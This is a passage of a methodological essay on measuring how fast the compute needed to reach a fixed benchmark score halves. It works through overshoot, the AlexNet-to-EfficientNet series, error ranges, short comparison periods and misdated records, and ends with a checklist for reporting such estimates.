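Suppose the newer model used eight times as much compute, or three doublings, and the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76. If the old recipe's loss falls by 0.03 per doubling, it would have needed five doublings to reach 0.76, so the new recipe saved two, a fourfold gain. If it falls by 0.015 per doubling, the old recipe would have needed ten, and the gain is 128-fold. The old recipe's curve also flattens as compute increases, so using its initial slope understates the gain. If the curve levels off above 0.76, the old recipe never reaches that loss, so there is no ratio to calculate.

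Model release dates can also distort the measured rate. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, that the slope changed because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and quickly trained several larger models. If that is right, part of the fall came from larger budgets, and some of the research was done earlier than the model releases suggest. A halving time measured only across the steep stretch would then treat two years of research as if it had happened in a few months.

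The losses might not be fully comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that its figures may not correct for this. The held-out sample is also small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining that, as Kaplan notes, teaches it to solve science problems and write code. A compute ratio at a fixed loss therefore measures only progress in pretraining.

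OpenAI could avoid most of the extrapolation by comparing models whose losses already match. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they were released almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. With the training compute of all four models, OpenAI could calculate a halving time at each loss and test directly whether progress is faster at the lower loss, which is the harder target. Patel and Han say that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends, to make them cheaper to run. A newer model trained this way uses more compute than its loss requires, so comparing its total with an older model's would understate the gain unless OpenAI corrected for the excess.

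## How these choices change the measured halving time

Many studies compare models by total training compute because developers report it more often than crossing compute. A model's total compute is its crossing compute multiplied by its overshoot factor, written here as *h*, so the size of the distortion depends on both models' overshoot:

measured gain = true gain × *h*(old) / *h*(new)

The measured gain is the old model's total compute divided by the new model's, and the true gain is the same ratio for crossing compute. In this invented example, crossing compute falls eightfold in 36 months, so the true halving time is 12 months:

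| Overshoot factor of the old model | Overshoot factor of the new model | Measured gain | Measured halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8× | 12 months |
| 1 | 4 | 2× | 36 months |
| 1 | 16 | 0.5× | none, since compute seems to have doubled |
| 4 | 1 | 32× | 7.2 months |

If two models overshoot the target by the same factor, the overshoot cancels when their total compute is compared, however large it is. The comparison understates progress if the later model overshoots by more, and overstates it if the later model overshoots by less. The same is true of a trend fitted to many models. For example, if crossing compute halves every 12 months while overshoot doubles every 24 months, total compute halves only every 24 months. If overshoot instead halves every 24 months, total compute halves every 8 months.

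When the target is the baseline's own final score, the baseline has an overshoot factor of 1, the lowest possible. Any overshoot in the new model then has nothing to cancel it and makes progress look slower.

The opposite bias arises only when the target is well below the old model's final score. MIRI's analysis has this problem at its lowest thresholds. Its baseline for thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 is GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the benchmark index. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scored 8.3, but the dataset has no compute estimate for it. Later models exceed their thresholds by less, because the analysis keeps only those that used less compute than any before them.

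At the threshold of 5, the measured reduction is 16-fold per year over 29 months, a halving time of 3 months. If GPT-4 had used ten times as much compute as that score required, the true reduction would be about sixfold per year and the halving time 4.6 months. MIRI gives the lower thresholds less weight for this reason and finds that the overall result isn't very sensitive to those weights.

### The AlexNet series with different ways of counting

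The AlexNet study publishes enough detail to show how much the counting rule matters. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, the study's public data file, dates AlexNet to June 1, 2012, and EfficientNet to May 28, 2019, 84 months later. A 44-fold gain over that period is 5.46 halvings, so the halving time is 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months, probably because they fitted a line through all six record-setting networks, which gives 15.8. Their summary table lists the period as six years, which would give 13 months, but the dates are about seven years apart.

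Suppose the study had instead counted 90 epochs for every network, the length of its standard run:

| Network | Epochs to AlexNet's score | Overshoot factor in a 90-epoch run | Gain from crossing compute | Gain from 90-epoch totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 11 | 4.3× | 0.39× |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 11 | 2.2× | 0.20× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 8.2 | 11× | 1.4× |
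| ShuffleNet v1 | 24 | 3.8 | 21× | 5.5× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 4.5 | 25× | 5.5× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 22 | 44× | 2.0× |

GoogLeNet would appear to need 2.6 times as much compute as AlexNet, although it reached AlexNet's score with 4.3 times less. The first network to improve on AlexNet would be SqueezeNet in 2016, and no network after ShuffleNet v1 in July 2017 would improve on it. The largest reduction over the seven years would be 5.5-fold, a halving time of 34 months. Ending the measurement when ShuffleNet v1 appeared would give 25 months.

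When every run has the same length, the ratio of total compute equals the ratio of operations per image, so it leaves out how quickly each network learns. It also isn't a good measure of the compute needed to run a network, because the networks finish with very different scores. Hernandez and Brown separately compared operations per image at equal accuracy, and found that a ShuffleNet, presumably a smaller version, matched AlexNet five years later with 18 times fewer operations, a halving time of about 15 months.

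Developers train for different numbers of epochs, and EfficientNet's published schedule is much longer than 90. *EfficientNet* (2019) describes a learning rate that falls by 3% every 2.4 epochs but doesn't state the total number of epochs. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020) lists 350 for the original EfficientNet-b0, and *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), which closely follows EfficientNet's training setup, also uses 350.

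At 0.39 billion operations per image, training EfficientNet-b0 for 350 epochs takes 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about twice as much as AlexNet's full run. Measured by total training compute, efficiency therefore halved over the same seven years in which the compute needed to first reach the target fell 44-fold. The formula gives the same result. EfficientNet-b0 reached the target at epoch 4, so its overshoot factor was 350 / 4, or about 88, and 44 / 88 is 0.5.

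Most of those 350 epochs go into the last few points of accuracy. *Designing Network Design Spaces* retrained EfficientNet-b0 with a simpler recipe and got a top-1 accuracy of 74.4% after 100 epochs and 75.0% after 250. The original run reached 76.3%, partly because of a better recipe. All three scores are far above AlexNet's score of about 56.5%. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) found that, on three smaller image datasets, training EfficientNet-b0 from scratch for 100 epochs instead of 20 took about five times as long and added 2 to 5 points.

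The next table compares the ways of counting, using the 84-month period for every row:

| What the calculation counts | AlexNet (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Newer network (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing compute, if a planned run cut EfficientNet-b0's compute threefold | 266 | 2.0 | 133× | 12 months |
| Crossing compute as measured | 266 | 6.0 | 44× | 15 months |
| The same, with AlexNet stopped at epoch 62 | 183 | 6.0 | 30× | 17 months |
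| Crossings of all newer networks recorded at twice the compute | 266 | 12 | 22× | 19 months |
| Crossings of all newer networks recorded at four times the compute | 266 | 24 | 11× | 24 months |
| 90 epochs for every network (best is ShuffleNet) | 266 | 48 | 5.5× | 34 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 trained for 100 epochs | 266 | 150 | 1.8× | 101 months |
| EfficientNet-b0's published 350 epochs | 266 | 524 | 0.5× | none |

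The rows with late crossings show roughly what the study would have found without its smoother learning-rate schedule, which often improved measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They assume every newer network crossed late. If EfficientNet-b0 alone had crossed at twice the compute, ShuffleNet v2 would still hold the record at 25-fold, and the halving time would be 18 months.

EfficientNet-b0 reached the target at epoch 4, when its learning-rate schedule had barely started. If the run used the published decay, the learning rate had fallen by at most 5% by then, compared with about 85-fold over 350 epochs. A run planned to end at the target would probably have needed fewer than 4 epochs. The threefold saving in the table is a guess based on ResNet-18, and it may be too large for a network that already needs so few epochs.

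### The baseline always crosses at the end of its run

Because AlexNet's final score is the target, any epochs at the end of its run that don't improve the score still count as compute needed to reach it. If Hernandez and Brown had trained AlexNet for 180 epochs and the second 90 had added nothing, they would have measured an 89-fold gain and a halving time of 13 months, with no change in the newer networks.

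AlexNet's real run had some of this waste. Its top-5 accuracy was 78.8% at epoch 62 and 79.1% at epoch 90. Hernandez and Brown mention this in a footnote and say they don't know of a manageable way to correct for it without making the measurement much harder to explain.

A simple remedy is to set the target slightly below the baseline's final score. Lowering it from 79.1% to 78.8% cuts AlexNet's compute by 31%. It should hardly affect the newer networks, which are still improving quickly when they pass the target. A network that gains 5 points with each doubling of compute would need only about 4% less. The gain would then be 30- to 32-fold and the halving time about 17 months. The comparison would also be more even, since both models would cross the target partway through a run.

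The remedy requires choosing how far to lower the target. AlexNet's learning rate fell tenfold after epoch 30 and again after epoch 60, so epoch 62 comes just after the second drop. AlexNet would probably still reach a slightly lower target at epoch 61 or 62. If the target were below AlexNet's accuracy before the second drop, AlexNet could reach it much earlier, perhaps around epoch 31, which would cut its compute by almost two thirds. If EfficientNet-b0 still needed 3 or 4 epochs, the gain would be 15-fold to 20-fold and the halving time 19 to 21 months.

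The margin should therefore be larger than the noise in the baseline's score but smaller than the jump from its last learning-rate drop. Even small differences in score matter where the curve is flat. Hernandez and Brown's appendix lists 79.0% for their own AlexNet and 79.1% for PyTorch's version. AlexNet gained only about 0.56 points per doubling of compute between epochs 62 and 90, so a difference of 0.1 points corresponds to about 13% of its compute.

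Researchers with enough compute for more training could avoid choosing a margin by training the baseline several times, with the schedule rescaled to 45, 60 and 90 epochs, for example. They could then use the shortest run that matches the full run to within the variation between seeds. This gives the baseline a B figure in the strict sense, which is the least compute needed to reach the score. The newer model would then need a planned run too.

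### How errors in compute affect the halving time

If one model's compute is wrong by a factor of two, the number of halvings is wrong by exactly one. That matters little when there are many halvings and a lot when there are few:

| Measured gain | Halvings | One halving as a share of the total | Halving time if the true gain is twice as large | Halving time if the true gain is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
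| 44× | 5.5 | 18% | 15% shorter | 22% longer |
| 10× | 3.3 | 30% | 23% shorter | 43% longer |
| 5× | 2.3 | 43% | 30% shorter | 76% longer |
| 2× | 1 | 100% | 50% shorter | no gain left |

The shares in the third column are a quick approximation. The last two columns are exact, and they are uneven because removing a halving changes the halving time more than adding one does. A study should therefore work out its error range in halvings and convert both ends to months, instead of attaching a plus-or-minus figure to the halving time.

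Independent errors in the two models' compute counts partly offset each other, so their sizes in halvings combine as the square root of the sum of squares. For example, a threefold error is 1.6 halvings, and two independent threefold errors combine to about 2.2. With errors that large, AlexNet's 5.5 halvings could be between 3.2 and 7.7, and the halving time between 11 and 26 months. A measured fivefold gain could really be almost no gain or a nearly 24-fold one. Hernandez and Brown's counts are more accurate because they counted operations the same way for every network.

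Averaging over more models doesn't remove errors that always point in the same direction. Counting AlexNet's training only to epoch 62 lowers the measured gain by 0.5 halvings, and a planned run for EfficientNet-b0 might raise it by as much as 1.6. These two corrections alone give a halving time of 12 to 17 months for the AlexNet series.

Trends based on the model that has used the least compute so far are also more sensitive to underestimates of compute than to overestimates. An overestimate usually drops a model from the list of records, but an underestimate can put a model on the list and change the slope. In early versions of MIRI's analysis, wrong database entries for two models, Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, helped raise the measured rate to about 200-fold per year. After correcting entries like these, MIRI reached a final estimate of 16- to 60-fold per year.

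MIRI also recalculated each trend after removing one record-setting model at a time. At the threshold of 5, which had seven record-setting models, the compute needed fell between 9-fold and 22-fold per year, so the halving time was between 2.7 and 3.8 months. At the threshold of 10, which had only three record-setting models, the compute needed fell between 1.15-fold and about 10 million-fold per year, so the halving time was between 16 days and almost five years.

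A commenter on the analysis suspected that the results depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. Like overshoot, an inefficient baseline makes any later model of average efficiency look like a breakthrough. Removing both models lowered MIRI's weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold per year but left the median at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still considered the drop in the average significant. That drop lengthens the halving time only from 2.1 to 2.2 months.

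Leaving out some of a model's compute can matter more than any of these errors. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* reports that an EfficientNet-b0 pretrained on ImageNet reached 97.4% on CIFAR-10 in at most 20 epochs, while one trained from scratch for 100 epochs reached 94.1%. Counting only the epochs on CIFAR-10 would make the pretrained network appear to need at most a fifth of the compute. But 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 are about a million images, and pretraining for 350 epochs on ImageNet would take about 450 million. If a study of halving time counts only the compute used after pretraining for one model, it has to do the same for the other.

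Language-model estimates have wide ranges even when their central values agree. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho's personal best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That is a halving time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 12 months. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training such as reinforcement learning, for which there is little public data.

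### Short periods

Errors affect the measured rate more over a short period, because the formula turns a one-off difference between two models into a yearly rate. A twofold error changes the rate by 0.14 halvings per year if the models are seven years apart, but by 12 halvings per year, an annual factor of about 4,000, if they are one month apart.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns about this by comparing GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out about a month apart. Extrapolating the fivefold difference in their compute over a year gives a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, and a halving time of 13 days. Much of the difference probably comes from the developers' choices about compute rather than from a month of research.

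MIRI describes a similar case at the threshold of 45. Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The trend at that threshold covers less than seven months and gives a reduction of about 30,000-fold per year. Removing Grok 3, the unusual first model, still leaves a reduction of more than 3,000-fold, so the short period is also a problem.

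In 2019, OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions. Two months later, a rerun trained from scratch reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute, which Hernandez and Brown report as a halving time of 25 days. The original system had trained for ten months while the game changed about every two weeks, so some of its extra compute went into adapting to new versions. Hernandez and Brown note that this result and the one for Go each came from a single research group over a short time, and they say that these rates belong to a different regime from those for images and translation.

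Dates themselves can be wrong, too. The public data file lists ResNet-50 as January 10, 2015, but its paper appeared on December 10 of that year. The file makes the same mistake for both translation comparisons, where the day and year are right but the month is always January:

| Comparison | Months apart in the file | Months between the papers | Halving time with the file's dates | Halving time with the papers' dates |
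|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq to Transformer (61×) | 36 | 33 | 6.1 months | 5.6 months |
| GNMT to Transformer (9×) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
| ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-b1 (10×) | 53 | 42 | 15.8 months | 12.5 months |

An error in the dates changes the period and the halving time by the same percentage. A three-month difference barely changes the halving time for Seq2Seq but shortens it by a quarter for GNMT. The AlexNet dates don't have the January error, so the 15-month figure doesn't change.

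Comparing similar models from one developer avoids some of these problems. MIRI compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, two open models that Alibaba released about 7.5 months apart. It estimates that training them took 8.6 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction and a halving time of 2.2 months. A twofold error in either figure would put the halving time between 1.7 and 3.0 months. The comparison also depends on whether the newer model runs in reasoning mode, where it clearly beats the older one but generates about seven times as many tokens on the benchmarks. Before the final training stages, the two models score about the same, so the newer one has little overshoot in that comparison.

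A study can use the table of errors to decide how long a period it needs to cover. To keep the effect of a twofold error to about 20%, the period needs to span roughly five halvings. That is about 40 months if the halving time is 8 months, and 15 months if it is 3 months.

### A checklist for reporting or judging an estimate

In the AlexNet series, the learning-rate schedule matters most, with an effect of one to two halvings. The baseline's last epochs account for about half a halving, and rounding EfficientNet-b0's crossing up to a whole epoch for at most 0.4. The order may differ for other series, so a report should give enough detail for readers to work it out. The right-hand column applies the checklist to Hernandez and Brown's study:

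| Item | What a report should state | The AlexNet study |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of crossing | Whether the figure is the compute an existing run had spent (A) or the compute of the cheapest run built to end at the target (B) | A for the newer networks, roughly B for AlexNet |
| Same method | Whether the old and new models share one way of finding the crossing and counting operations | Mostly, but EfficientNet-b0's crossing came from its developers |
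| Target | The score, the dataset and the margin below the baseline's final score | 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, with no margin |
| Schedule | Its shape and planned length, and how much of it the model had completed at the crossing | Smooth over 90 epochs for most networks, stepped for AlexNet |
| Scoring protocol | How the model is scored, how often, and the rule for a noisy curve | One center crop, with first touch counted in whole epochs |
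| Seeds | The number of runs for each model, their spread and any runs that failed | One epoch count per network, with no spread |
| Compute count | The counting method, and whether it includes pretraining and data from other models | Operations counted consistently, with a wrong unit in one column |
| Period | The exact dates and the number of halvings between them | 84 months and 5.5 halvings |
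| Error range | The range in halvings, with one-sided errors listed separately | No range, but a footnote gives the 62-epoch result |
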